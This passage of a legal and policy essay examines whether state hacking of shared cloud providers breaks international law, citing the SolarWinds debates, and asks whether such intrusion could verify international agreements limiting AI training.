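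The intruder pays none of this unless another state can make it do so, which is a question for international law. In the meantime, domestic rules mostly move the cost from one victim to another. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation can't escape paying compensation merely because outsiders broke in. It must prove that it was in no way responsible for the damage. It must also show that its security was appropriate, though the break-in alone doesn't prove that it wasn't. If a foreign state broke into a European hospital's supplier, the hospital might therefore have to pay for its own checks, for lawyers to show that it had taken proper care, and, if they failed, for its patients' fears. Under the American ruling, patients who could show only a risk of harm would get nothing from the hospital and would have to bear that risk themselves.

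### When confidentiality protects lives

For many organisations, these harms are mainly financial, but humanitarian organisations hold information that can get people killed if it is exposed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) receives confidential accounts from detainees, witnesses and the parties to armed conflicts. If a prison's commander learned that a detainee had described ill-treatment there, the detainee could face reprisals.

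Someone in that position would gain little from waiting to see whether the harm happens and then suing. The detainee could probably never connect the reprisal to a computer intrusion in another country, and no payment would undo the harm.

Loss of trust is also more dangerous for the ICRC than for a company. Its staff normally travel without military protection, and they rely on every side accepting them as neutral and on people believing that what they say will stay private. If word spread that a foreign intelligence service could have opened the ICRC's files, witnesses might stop talking and armed groups might stop letting its staff through, even if nobody had read the files.

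The ICRC generally avoids putting an office in or near a military base, because an attack on the base could hit the office too. It can't easily separate its computing from military users in the same way. Humanitarian organisations use the same software and cloud services as governments and armies, the customers that foreign spies most want to reach. No independent alternative exists for the whole chain from chips to networks, and moving away from the large providers could also weaken security. The detainee has no say in which supplier the organisation chooses, and he can't protect himself by changing a password.

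## What international law offers third states and customers

A detainee whose testimony sits on a shared server can't stop a foreign state from breaking in, so it matters whether the law forbids the break-in. No treaty governs peacetime spying in general. Lawyers therefore ask whether an operation broke some broader rule, and they disagree even about the SolarWinds campaign, whose main facts have been public for years.

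Two 2022 articles in the *European Journal of International Law* disagreed about whether the SolarWinds campaign was legal. *Not Illegal* (Eichensehr, 2022) argued that it probably broke no existing rule of international law, while *Illegal* (Coco, Dias and van Benthem, 2022) argued that it probably broke several. Michael Schmitt's *Top Expert Backgrounder*, published by Just Security in December 2020, had reached much the same conclusion as *Not Illegal*. Schmitt edited the *Tallinn Manual*, an influential but non-binding study by legal experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations.

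Both Schmitt and Coco's group accept that international law doesn't ban espionage as such, and that spies get no exemption from other rules. They disagree about whether the SVR broke any of those rules.

### SolarWinds, rule by rule

*Sovereignty* is a state's authority over its own territory and government. Lawyers who treat it as a binding rule think a cyber operation can violate it by causing harm on another state's territory or by interfering with work that only governments do, such as defence and diplomacy.

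The SolarWinds hack caused no known physical damage, so Coco and colleagues rely on the repairs. CISA told users to reinstall the affected programs, and some of the Tallinn experts thought that having to reinstall essential software was enough of a loss to count. Orion kept running, but Coco and colleagues argue that it had lost a core function because nobody would use network-monitoring software that lets intruders in.

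Schmitt thinks the need to replace equipment is the best argument for a breach on territorial grounds, but still calls it "quite a stretch", because the victim replaces the equipment only if it discovers the spying and then decides to. Russell Buchan objects in Völkerrechtsblog's *Eye on the Spy* (2021) that most intrusions require some repair, so a test based on repairs would outlaw nearly all of them. The argument about Orion's lost function has the same problem, since any program that a spy gets through has failed to keep spies out. Buchan would rather drop the requirement of harm and treat every entry without consent into systems on a state's soil, whoever owns them, as a breach. That rule is more consistent, but it is law only if enough states accept it.

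Coco and colleagues argue that remote control over systems at the Treasury and the State Department is itself an interference with government work, and therefore a breach. Schmitt replies that interference means making a government's work harder, which reading its files doesn't do. Disconnecting Orion may well have made the agencies' work harder, but they disconnected it only after discovering the spying, so an argument based on the disconnection depends on the same chain of events as the argument about repairs.

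The rule of *non-intervention* forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Schmitt thinks SolarWinds clearly falls outside the rule, because the SVR wanted information and wasn't trying to force any decision. Coco and colleagues point out that the campaign led the United States to rearrange its spending priorities during a pandemic. They add that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) defined the rule in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment without mentioning intention, so a foreseeable effect on policy may be enough, though they acknowledge that experts disagree. Schmitt's argument is stronger, because almost any costly wrong makes a government spend money it would rather have spent on something else.

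*Due diligence* is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm that comes from its territory. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines that hit British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known about them. The court said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Coco and colleagues apply this rule to Russia. Eichensehr regards due diligence in cyberspace as an emerging rule. The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) denies that it is binding there, because states have described it as a voluntary norm.

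Even if the duty is binding, the Corfu Channel version helps only if the spying violated another state's rights, so it depends mostly on the argument about sovereignty. Coco and colleagues therefore add the *no-harm principle*, which covers significant cross-border harm even from lawful activities. The UN's International Law Commission limited its work on this principle to physical effects. Coco and colleagues reply that it did so for practical reasons, and that states accepted a similar duty for non-physical harm in old treaties against radio interference. These duties matter most when nobody can prove who carried out an intrusion, since Russia's failure to stop the SVR adds little if the SVR is known to have done it.

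Another argument relies on a treaty that protects foreign businesses from unfair competition. The treaty seems a poor fit, because the SVR was not competing with SolarWinds or its customers for business.

*Human rights law* gives bystanders a better argument, because the right to privacy belongs to individuals whether or not they were targets. Coco and colleagues cite the UN human rights office's view that collecting and keeping communications data interferes with privacy even if nobody reads it. The interference is unlawful unless it has a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

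But a state might not owe this duty to people abroad. The main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires each state to respect and ensure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States has long read this as excluding people outside its territory. Coco and colleagues prefer the view of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, that a state can have jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls their enjoyment of their rights. They also argue that a victim's own state may have failed in its duty to protect people's privacy if it knew of the danger and could have acted.

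No binding rule protects the integrity of supply chains as such. In 2015, UN experts recommended that states take steps to protect it, but this norm is voluntary. Coco and colleagues accept that legal protection depends on who uses a product and for what purpose. Sending a backdoor to 18,000 customers is therefore not a separate breach of international law.

Eichensehr's conclusion seems the safer one for the law as it stood in 2021. The United States' conduct supports her conclusion, since it imposed sanctions on Russia without calling the campaign illegal. Her case is weakest on sovereignty, on which governments have since published many more statements.

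### When the claimant is not the target

Most of the arguments against Russia concern harm to the United States as the target, including intrusions into its agencies and disruption to its budget. In the earlier example of the Kenyan insurer whose records sit in an Irish data centre, no government agency is affected. If an intruder enters the data centre without damaging anything, Ireland would have to argue that the entry itself was unlawful.

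If a foreign service had sent agents into the building, Ireland would have a strong case. *Don't Do as I Do*, an article on American reactions to Russian and Chinese spying, describes using spies on another state's soil as an obvious violation of its sovereignty, but remote spying as harder to classify. Governments disagree about whether breaking in remotely is equivalent to sending agents.

| State or group | Is sovereignty a separate binding rule in cyberspace? | Is remote entry without damage a breach? |
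|---|---|---|
| African Union (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| New Zealand (2020, updated 2025) | Yes | Not always |
| United States (2021) | It has not committed itself | Not by itself |
| United Kingdom (2021) | No | No, unless it amounts to intervention |

The African Union adopted its common position in January 2024 on behalf of 55 member states, more than a quarter of the world's total. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry, 2024) argues that this statement makes it very difficult to maintain that harmless cyber espionage is lawful. Brazil also treats sovereignty as a standalone rule, according to a collection of national positions kept by CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre linked to NATO. In 2025 Thailand affirmed that sovereignty applies in full to states' conduct in cyberspace, and South Korea took a similar view.

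New Zealand accepts sovereignty as a rule but, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, rejects the African conclusion that it prohibits every unauthorised intrusion into a foreign system. It also thinks states may take necessary measures with minimally destructive effects to defend themselves against malicious activity. One of its reasons for caution, according to CCDCOE's *National position of New Zealand (2020)*, is that part of cyberspace has no clear link to any territory. This is a difficulty in a cloud, where the provider moves data between countries and an intruder may not know where a server is, although an intruder that doesn't know could choose not to enter.

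Britain regards sovereignty as a general principle that doesn't by itself prohibit anything in cyberspace beyond intervention. The UK government reasons that any prohibition needs a clear basis in a treaty or in *customary law*, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and believe they must do. *In Defense of Sovereignty in the Wake of Tallinn 2.0* offers a counterargument based on a 1970 UN declaration, which lawyers widely regard as reflecting customary law. The declaration lists sovereign equality separately from non-intervention and declares each state's territorial integrity inviolable. The separate entry would have been unnecessary if sovereignty added nothing to non-intervention.

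The American position falls between these views. In its statement in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), the United States rejects any absolute ban on remote operations involving computers in another state, especially operations with little or no effect there. It also accepts that some operations could break international law even if they involve neither force nor intervention, but it doesn't say which ones or adopt a separate rule of sovereignty. The Defense Department was more permissive in 2020, when its general counsel found too little consistent practice to conclude that customary law generally prohibits such operations. Skingsley (2021), in *The SolarWinds hack*, notes that under the department's views, SolarWinds would not be a violation if it was only espionage.

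Further negotiation hasn't resolved the disagreement. A UN working group open to all member states finished in 2025, and its final report recorded "diverse views" on sovereignty, state responsibility and due diligence (Gronke and Steinbrecher, *International law*, 2026). The permanent forum that replaced it held its first plenary session in July 2026, where China submitted a paper on what it calls "digital sovereignty" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance*, 2026). Agencies from 13 countries have linked China to intrusions into carriers around the world.

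Widespread spying makes customary law hard to identify, because it suggests that many states think they may spy. Buchan replies that secret conduct can't create a permission, because a state that hides or denies its spying isn't claiming a right to do it. This is a good answer to the claim that custom has created an exception for espionage. But it doesn't prove that the prohibition covers remote entry, and the strict states and Britain disagree about whether it does.

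Even the strict view protects host states better than customers, because it treats entry as a breach against the state where the machine is. In the insurer's case that is Ireland, so Kenya would have no territorial claim, although it belongs to the African Union and its citizens' records are the ones at risk. The United States would have none either, although the intruder broke into an American company. A country that keeps most of its data abroad could therefore have no claim even if the strict view were accepted.

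### Why two states cannot consent for a third

Suppose states A and B sign an AI agreement that allows each to break into the other's computers to check compliance. B's developers rent chips from a data centre in state C, which hasn't signed. A breaks into the data centre's computers to see what the developers are training.

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. Article 35 adds that a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. B can therefore give up only its own objections to A's intrusion, not C's. Similarly, two neighbours who agree to search each other's houses don't gain the right to search a third neighbour's garage, even if one of them rents space in it.

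On the British view, A could argue that it needs no permission from C because entry without damage isn't a breach, but then its agreement with B is irrelevant to its position towards C. On the African Union's view, A needs C's consent, and the agreement with B doesn't supply it. The agreement doesn't make an unlawful intrusion in C lawful on either view.

C's silence isn't written acceptance, and the cloud company can't consent on C's behalf. If C did consent, it could no longer complain that the entry violated its sovereignty, but other tenants could still have rights under privacy or contract law. C's criminal law might still forbid the entry unless C changed that law, and A's officers would risk prosecution if they travelled to C.

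### Countermeasures and necessity

A state that has broken a rule can sometimes offer a legal excuse. The main ones are in the *Articles on State Responsibility*, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as customary law.

A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law or repair the damage. Under Article 49, the injured state may take one only against the state responsible. Eichensehr explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that attribution therefore matters before a victim takes countermeasures. If B breaks an AI agreement, A may be entitled to take countermeasures against B, but this doesn't excuse a breach of A's duties to C.

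The Commission's commentary accepts that countermeasures may incidentally affect third states. For example, if state A suspended a trade agreement with state B, companies in state C might lose business, but C could not complain if A owed it nothing under that agreement. If A broke into a data centre in C, however, and C has a right to be free from such entry, A would be breaking a duty it owes directly to C.

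Countermeasures are also hard to use as a basis for verification, even against B, because they require an actual breach. A state that takes them in the mistaken belief that there has been a breach is itself breaking the law, and a state that breaks in to find out doesn't yet know whether its intrusion is legally excused. At most, A could argue that B had already broken some other duty, such as a promise to admit inspectors, and that breaking in would pressure B to comply with it.

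A could also try to hold C responsible. If C knew that B was using its data centre to violate A's rights and did nothing, C might have broken its duty of due diligence, and A could then take countermeasures against C. Britain could hardly make this argument while denying that due diligence is binding in cyberspace. C would also usually have a good defence, because neither a host government nor a cloud provider normally knows what each tenant is computing.

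*Necessity* is more promising for an intruder, since it doesn't require C to have done anything wrong. But under Article 25, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed. A state that helped to create the danger can't claim necessity.

Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning a dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the ICJ rejected the plea, mainly because the environmental dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. But the Court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain to happen.

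Routine checks on an AI agreement would fail this test. A state that checks is by definition uncertain, and it could normally ask B for an inspection or C for help. An emergency would be harder to judge. Suppose A had strong evidence that B was about to finish training a dangerous system on servers in C, and C had refused to act. A brief entry to confirm this might do C little harm. But reading files wouldn't remove the danger, so A would have to show that it had no other way of learning enough to act. Schmitt raised a similar objection to a necessity plea after SolarWinds, arguing that American operations against Russia were unlikely to end the intrusion and that other measures were already dealing with it.

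Article 27 leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must compensate others for material loss. If an emergency intrusion by A forced tenants in C to investigate their systems, C could accept the plea of necessity and still ask A to cover the cost.

### Neutrality in wartime

The law of neutrality applies only during armed conflict between states, and Schmitt knew of no state or expert who thought that intelligence gathering alone could start such a conflict. Ireland therefore can't invoke neutrality against a state that spies in peacetime.

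Once a war begins, Hague Convention V of 1907 protects neutral states. Their territory is inviolable, and the *belligerents* (the states at war) may not move troops or convoys of munitions across it. But under Article 8, a neutral state doesn't have to stop belligerents from using telegraph or telephone cables on its territory, whether the state or a private company owns them.

Applied to the internet, Article 8 is most naturally read as letting a neutral carrier relay a belligerent's data without taking sides. Some lawyers compare malicious code to a convoy of munitions, but a carrier usually can't tell one packet of data from another. On either view, Article 8 covers what the neutral state must prevent, and it doesn't bar a belligerent from copying the data of the neutral state's own people as it passes through a cable. For data on a server, the neutral state could rely on the inviolability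 of its territory, but it would again have to show that remote entry violates territory.

States have addressed the issue unevenly. Vindobona's *Austria's Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law* reports that Austria, which is permanently neutral, covered neutrality in its national statement. At the UN, China and Cuba have resisted language on the law of armed conflict, arguing that it would encourage states to militarise cyberspace. Britain replies that this law exists to limit the effects of war, so applying it doesn't encourage anyone to fight.

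### What victims have actually obtained

Victims most often get a public accusation against the state blamed for the intrusion. This can help them look for the right intruder, but it commits the accuser to very little. The UK government distinguishes between accusing a state of breaking the law and accusing it only of hostile conduct, and says an accuser has no general duty to publish its evidence. A small state may therefore have to trust another government's claim about who entered its networks.

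When states respond at all, they usually impose sanctions. These count as *retorsion*, an unfriendly but lawful act, if no treaty forbids the state from imposing them. A government can use them without proving that the spying was illegal, as the United States did against Russia in 2021. In July 2020 the EU froze the assets of people and organisations it linked to several attacks, including NotPetya and Cloud Hopper, a campaign that broke into IT-service companies to reach their clients. Asset freezes put pressure on the owners but don't compensate the victims.

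A government could instead claim compensation from the intruder on behalf of its citizens and companies. It would have to prove a breach, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states accept its authority. An injured state that lacks the means to take countermeasures might want allies to take them on its behalf, but the law on such *collective countermeasures* is unsettled. *New Zealand's updated position statement on The Application of International Law* (MFAT, 2025) gives the country's updated views on them.

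*State immunity* generally prevents one state's courts from trying another, so customers can rarely sue a foreign state at home. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware and recorded his calls. He relied on an exception to immunity that covers only wrongs that take place entirely in the United States, which would exclude nearly every remote intrusion. A federal appeals court rejected his case because the operators had worked from abroad.

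English courts have been more willing to hear such cases. In 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed two Bahraini dissidents living in Britain to proceed against Bahrain over alleged spyware on their laptops. The dissidents claimed psychiatric harm, and the court relied on an exception to state immunity for personal injury caused by an act in Britain. The same exception covers damage to tangible property, but a company whose only loss was the cost of checking its network probably couldn't use it. The dissidents were also the alleged targets, who can show more easily than third parties that someone meant to spy on them.

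People outside the spying state have had some success with human rights law. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), an American and an Italian who lived outside Britain complained that its agencies might have intercepted their messages in bulk. The European Court of Human Rights held that any interference took place in Britain, where the agencies would have intercepted and searched the messages, so Britain had to respect the two men's privacy. It found a violation without requiring either man to prove that he was a target. The judgment might not cover GCHQ's collection inside Belgacom, which took place abroad. The court has no authority over the United States or China, and Russia left its system in 2022.

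No public record shows that an intruding state has compensated a customer in an uninvolved state for the SolarWinds, Exchange, Salt Typhoon or Belgacom intrusions. Customers have received warnings and patches, mostly from the companies the intruders came through. Customers can sometimes sue those companies, depending on their contracts and local law. In 2022 SolarWinds agreed to pay $26 million to settle a lawsuit over the breach, but the money was for shareholders who claimed losses on their shares.

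## Intrusion as a way to verify AI agreements

A government that broke into a foreign cloud to check compliance with an AI agreement could claim a better motive than the spies behind SolarWinds or Salt Typhoon. If advanced AI is as dangerous as many researchers fear, uninvolved states would also benefit if it discovered a violation. Two proposals from 2025 give intelligence agencies a role in restraining AI development, but neither provides for entering a commercial cloud that ordinary customers share.

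### Espionage as the bottom rung of a ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers will deter one another from racing to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, fearing that the rival would dominate it or that nobody would control the AI. Knowing this, states would hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

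Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying on AI developers' workplace messages, staff devices and facilities. The next rungs, in order, are covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks on the same places, and wider hostilities. They put stealing a model's weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although copying the weights leaves the originals intact. They think an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Slack is a shared provider, so even the lowest rung could expose bystanders.

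Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency, such as inspections, so that they needn't rely on spying alone. A state could then tell a dangerous project from a data centre that merely runs AI services for consumers, and would be less likely to sabotage those services by mistake. The proposal doesn't rule out spying on them, however. Without inspections, a spy might have to look inside a data centre to learn that it was harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish espionage, which a state does alone, from verification, which states do together, so verification by intrusion would count as espionage in their scheme.

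Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the nuclear comparison holds. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, with no obvious point at which a rival should act. Developers might hide a project or spread it over many sites. An attacker might be hard to identify, and the victim could rebuild a wrecked data centre. Threats of sabotage may also lack credibility, because carrying them out could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike.

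In a reply posted under their article, someone who appears to be one of the paper's authors proposes a clearer red line: thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expects this to take months and to be noticeable in time for sabotage. But the red line concerns what the AIs are doing, which photographs taken from outside can't show, so a state that adopted it would depend heavily on inspectors or spies.

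### Article X of the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Verification would rely mainly on tracking AI chips and gathering them in monitored facilities.

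Article X deals with intelligence:

- Parties check on one another with their own capabilities, including "intelligence community resources".
- Each party uses its national technical means (NTM) in a way consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law".
- Parties may not interfere with one another's NTM or deliberately hide things from them.
- The article encourages parties, without obliging them, to help detect dangerous AI activities in countries outside the agreement, and to support the use of NTM there.

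Whether this would let a party break into a cloud depends on how it is interpreted. Intelligence agencies do hack, so "intelligence community resources" could include hacking. But in their commentary, Scher and colleagues describe NTM as satellite imagery, signals collection and "other remote sensing". The reference to international law doesn't settle the question, because states disagree about whether remote entry is lawful.

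The draft mentions cyber operations in Article XII, which allows parties to sabotage a dangerous project as a last resort. Article X has no similar wording, which is some evidence that it does not permit hacking. Article XII also requires parties to minimise harm to bystanders. The only protections in Article X are confidentiality rules, which require inspectors to protect the inspected party's secrets and the treaty's technical body to protect any confidential information it receives. If Article X did permit intrusion, an intruder would have no duty under it to a cloud's other customers.

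If Article X counted network intrusion as NTM, the ban on interference could also restrict ordinary security work. A state can comply with the ban by leaving its rival's satellites alone, but under this reading, a cloud company that found the intruder and changed the stolen key might put its own government in breach. Even ordinary encryption might look like deliberate concealment. If companies held back from these defenses, customers would also be less safe from criminals, which is a good reason to read the article narrowly.

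### An argument for intrusion

Someone who wanted to defend verification by intrusion could argue as follows:

1. Satellites can't see what chips compute.
2. A state may refuse to admit inspectors, or may stage what they see.
3. States tolerate spying, and arms-control treaties have protected NTM.
4. An intruder can confine itself to facts about compliance.
5. Intrusion is therefore a legitimate way to check an AI agreement.

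### What satellites miss

Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Closer measurements may not show this either. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify chips' activity from their power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to disguise it (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider such measurements too coarse to check compliance with bans on specific types of training (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND).

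Small sites are even harder to find. The draft treaty would ban keeping more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would fit in an ordinary office building, where a satellite would be very unlikely to detect them.

The premise is therefore sound, but it supports any method that reveals more than satellites do, and intrusion may not reveal enough. In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues accept that cyber operations can reveal important information, but doubt that they would give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

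That shortfall matters to a state seeking reassurance. Suppose it puts the probability that its rival is cheating at *p*, and its intruders can see a fraction *q* of the rival's computing. If a forbidden project could equally well be anywhere, and the intruders would recognise it on sight, then finding nothing lowers the probability of cheating to

*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*).

With *p* at 10 per cent and half the computing in view, a clean result lowers the suspicion only to about 5 per cent. To lower it to 1 per cent, the intruders would have to see about 91 per cent of the rival's computing. They would need to see even more if the rival expected them, because it would put the project where they were least likely to look. A state that wanted real reassurance would have to enter nearly all of its rival's clouds, exposing nearly all of their customers.

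### When inspectors can't get in

Disputes over inspections have narrowed arms-control agreements before. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

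The draft treaty could have similar problems. Inspecting a suspicious site would require consensus on an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. If the Council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving in that time, but the operators could still stop a program or send its data elsewhere over the network.

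Intelligence has helped in such situations. Scher and colleagues cite Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, where satellite images and documents supplied by governments helped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In North Korea, intelligence about undeclared plutonium led the IAEA to require a special inspection. In that case, inspectors learned from the intelligence where to look, but it did not replace them.

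Baker and colleagues suggest that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal itself a breach. A state would then gain much less by turning inspectors away.

Staging can be made harder too. One of the systems that Harack and colleagues describe would work in four steps:

1. Hardware in the inspected data centre records a short code, called a *cryptographic commitment*, for the data and software involved in each computation. The code doesn't reveal what they contain.
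2. The inspected state later supplies the originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and checked.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the codes, so the state can't substitute innocent files afterwards.
4. They test whether the work followed the rules and release only the result.

Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the technical methods, which they expect cheats could evade until much more research is done. They note that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, though it is unclear how well these would work. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods need years of research, but that physical inspections could often substitute for them. The difficulty of getting reliable access is therefore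 a stronger argument for intrusion under an agreement signed next year than under one signed in 2032.

Neither cryptographic codes nor inspectors help with a data centre that nobody has declared. National intelligence is most useful there, and Baker and colleagues include it as the last of their six methods, partly because it may work without the inspected state's cooperation. But the owner of a large commercial cloud advertises it, so inspectors know where to go. A cheat could hide a project among the cloud's customers, but the provider's records would be an obvious place for inspectors to start.

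A state could also deceive intruders by leaving false records or moving the forbidden work to machines with no outside connection. The intruders would then expose the cloud's ordinary customers and be falsely reassured.

### What arms control protected

Cold War treaties protected a kind of spying. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to check compliance using national technical means (NTM), such as satellites, and not to interfere with the other's. Each knew that the other's satellites were watching its missile sites, and preferred this to having no way to check.

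Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, searched an Uppsala University database of 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015 for clauses protecting national technical means (NTM). They found ten clauses against interfering with NTM and seven against concealment, all in bilateral treaties. They think a multilateral AI treaty that protected NTM would be new and useful.

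Such a clause might not be entirely new. Scher and colleagues point to similar wording in the multilateral Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, so Uppsala's count may depend on how the database classifies clauses. But even a multilateral clause binds only the states that accept it.

After an intrusion into a shared cloud provider, thousands of customers may have to change their passwords and rebuild computers. A satellite passing over a missile base doesn't create this work for people living nearby or their employers, because it doesn't enter anyone's network.

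Signals collection complicates the precedent, because both Uppsala's researchers and Scher and colleagues include it in NTM, yet it can affect few bystanders or many. An antenna that picks up radio signals from a missile test receives what the missile is already transmitting. MUSCULAR, which tapped cloud companies' private links, was also signals collection, and it copied bystanders' data in bulk. The arms-control precedent is strongest for observation from outside and gives much less support to entering a system that other people rely on.

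States also tolerate hacking only up to a point, as the American sanctions over SolarWinds showed. Baker and colleagues describe intelligence activities as a well-established way to verify agreements, but warn that they are more adversarial than other methods and would be harder for outsiders to verify. A government that used stolen files to accuse a rival would have to either publish them, perhaps revealing how it got in, or ask everyone to trust it.

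### Looking only for violations

An intruder checking an AI agreement might need to know only how many chips a customer was using, for how long, and how they were connected, so it might not need to read anyone's email or copy a model. The SolarWinds campaign showed that an intelligence agency can choose to be selective.

In a shared cloud, however, even these few facts reveal a lot. Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Records of its use could show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing and where its bottlenecks are. These records may also become more revealing over time, because better AI could draw conclusions from them that nobody can draw today. An intruder looking for the one customer who is breaking the agreement would probably also have to search the usage records of many customers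 who are complying with it.

Daley proposes that monitoring should have what he calls *filterability*, meaning that it would separate the answer about compliance from everything else and the inspected party could check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but not across a whole agreement involving a hostile state. An intruder can't offer filterability, because the inspected party isn't supposed to know about the intrusion. The intruder may well take only what it needs, but nobody outside its own government can confirm that.

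### How a check can become an attack

Access gained for reading can often be used for sabotage too. An intruder who takes over an administrator's account to see which training runs are in progress may also be able to stop those runs, change their settings or delete their data. A provider can create read-only accounts, and an intruder who stole one could do much less damage. But a provider that discovers one stolen account doesn't know whether the intruder has others.

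The intruder can also use what it learns in an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage before covert sabotage because spies find out "what to target". Under Article XII of the draft treaty, a state that found credible evidence of a violation could go on to sabotage the project. The inspected party would therefore have reason to treat a check as preparation for an attack, even if the inspecting state hoped to find nothing.

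The suspicion could last after the intruder had gone. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this makes sabotage easier to hide. For the same reason, a developer who has found an intruder can't easily tell whether a disappointing model results from tampering, an ordinary bug or bad luck. The developer might have to repeat months of expensive work even if the intruder only read a few records.

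The provider would have to respond before it knew the intruder's purpose. The safest response to a possible attack is to cut off access and shut down the affected systems, which could interrupt service for customers with no connection to AI. ConnectWise's customers lost access to their backups for days this way. The two governments would face a similar but more dangerous decision if either believed the other had begun to sabotage its most important AI project.

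Announcing the check in advance would avoid the misunderstanding, but it would also give the inspected state time to hide the evidence. If that state was willing to allow the check, the intruding state could ask for an inspection instead.

A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. If a party to an agreement had refused inspectors and seemed to be running a secret data centre that served nobody else, spying on that data centre would expose few bystanders and might be the only way to learn the truth. A commercial cloud differs on each of these points, and most of its customers never promised to limit AI.

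### The United States and China in late 2026

So far, the United States and China have announced no limits on AI that either would need to verify. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue covers the risks and benefits of the technology (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

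On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents would take the dialogue further at their planned meeting in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

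These plans resemble the kind of bargain Daley finds plausible, in which rivals keep developing AI but warn each other of dangerous surprises. His version would also require each side to declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, neither of which the reported plans require. If a cloud company found a foreign intruder among its AI chips, the two governments might be able to use the new channel to ask what the intruder was doing, although neither has said publicly that the channel covers break-ins.

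## Who would be exposed inside a hyperscale AI cloud

A government checking an agreement to limit AI training needs to know how many chips a developer is using, for how long, where, and for what kind of work. Cloud providers already record the first three for billing, and those records contain none of the customer's files. The number of bystanders an intruder would expose therefore depends largely on where in the cloud it looks for these facts.

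### What a rental record can show

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. If each of *n* chips can do *r* operations a second, and the developer gets a fraction *u* of that speed in practice, a run of *C* operations takes

*C* / (*nru*) seconds.

At 40 per cent use, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second would together do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, which is a hundred times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

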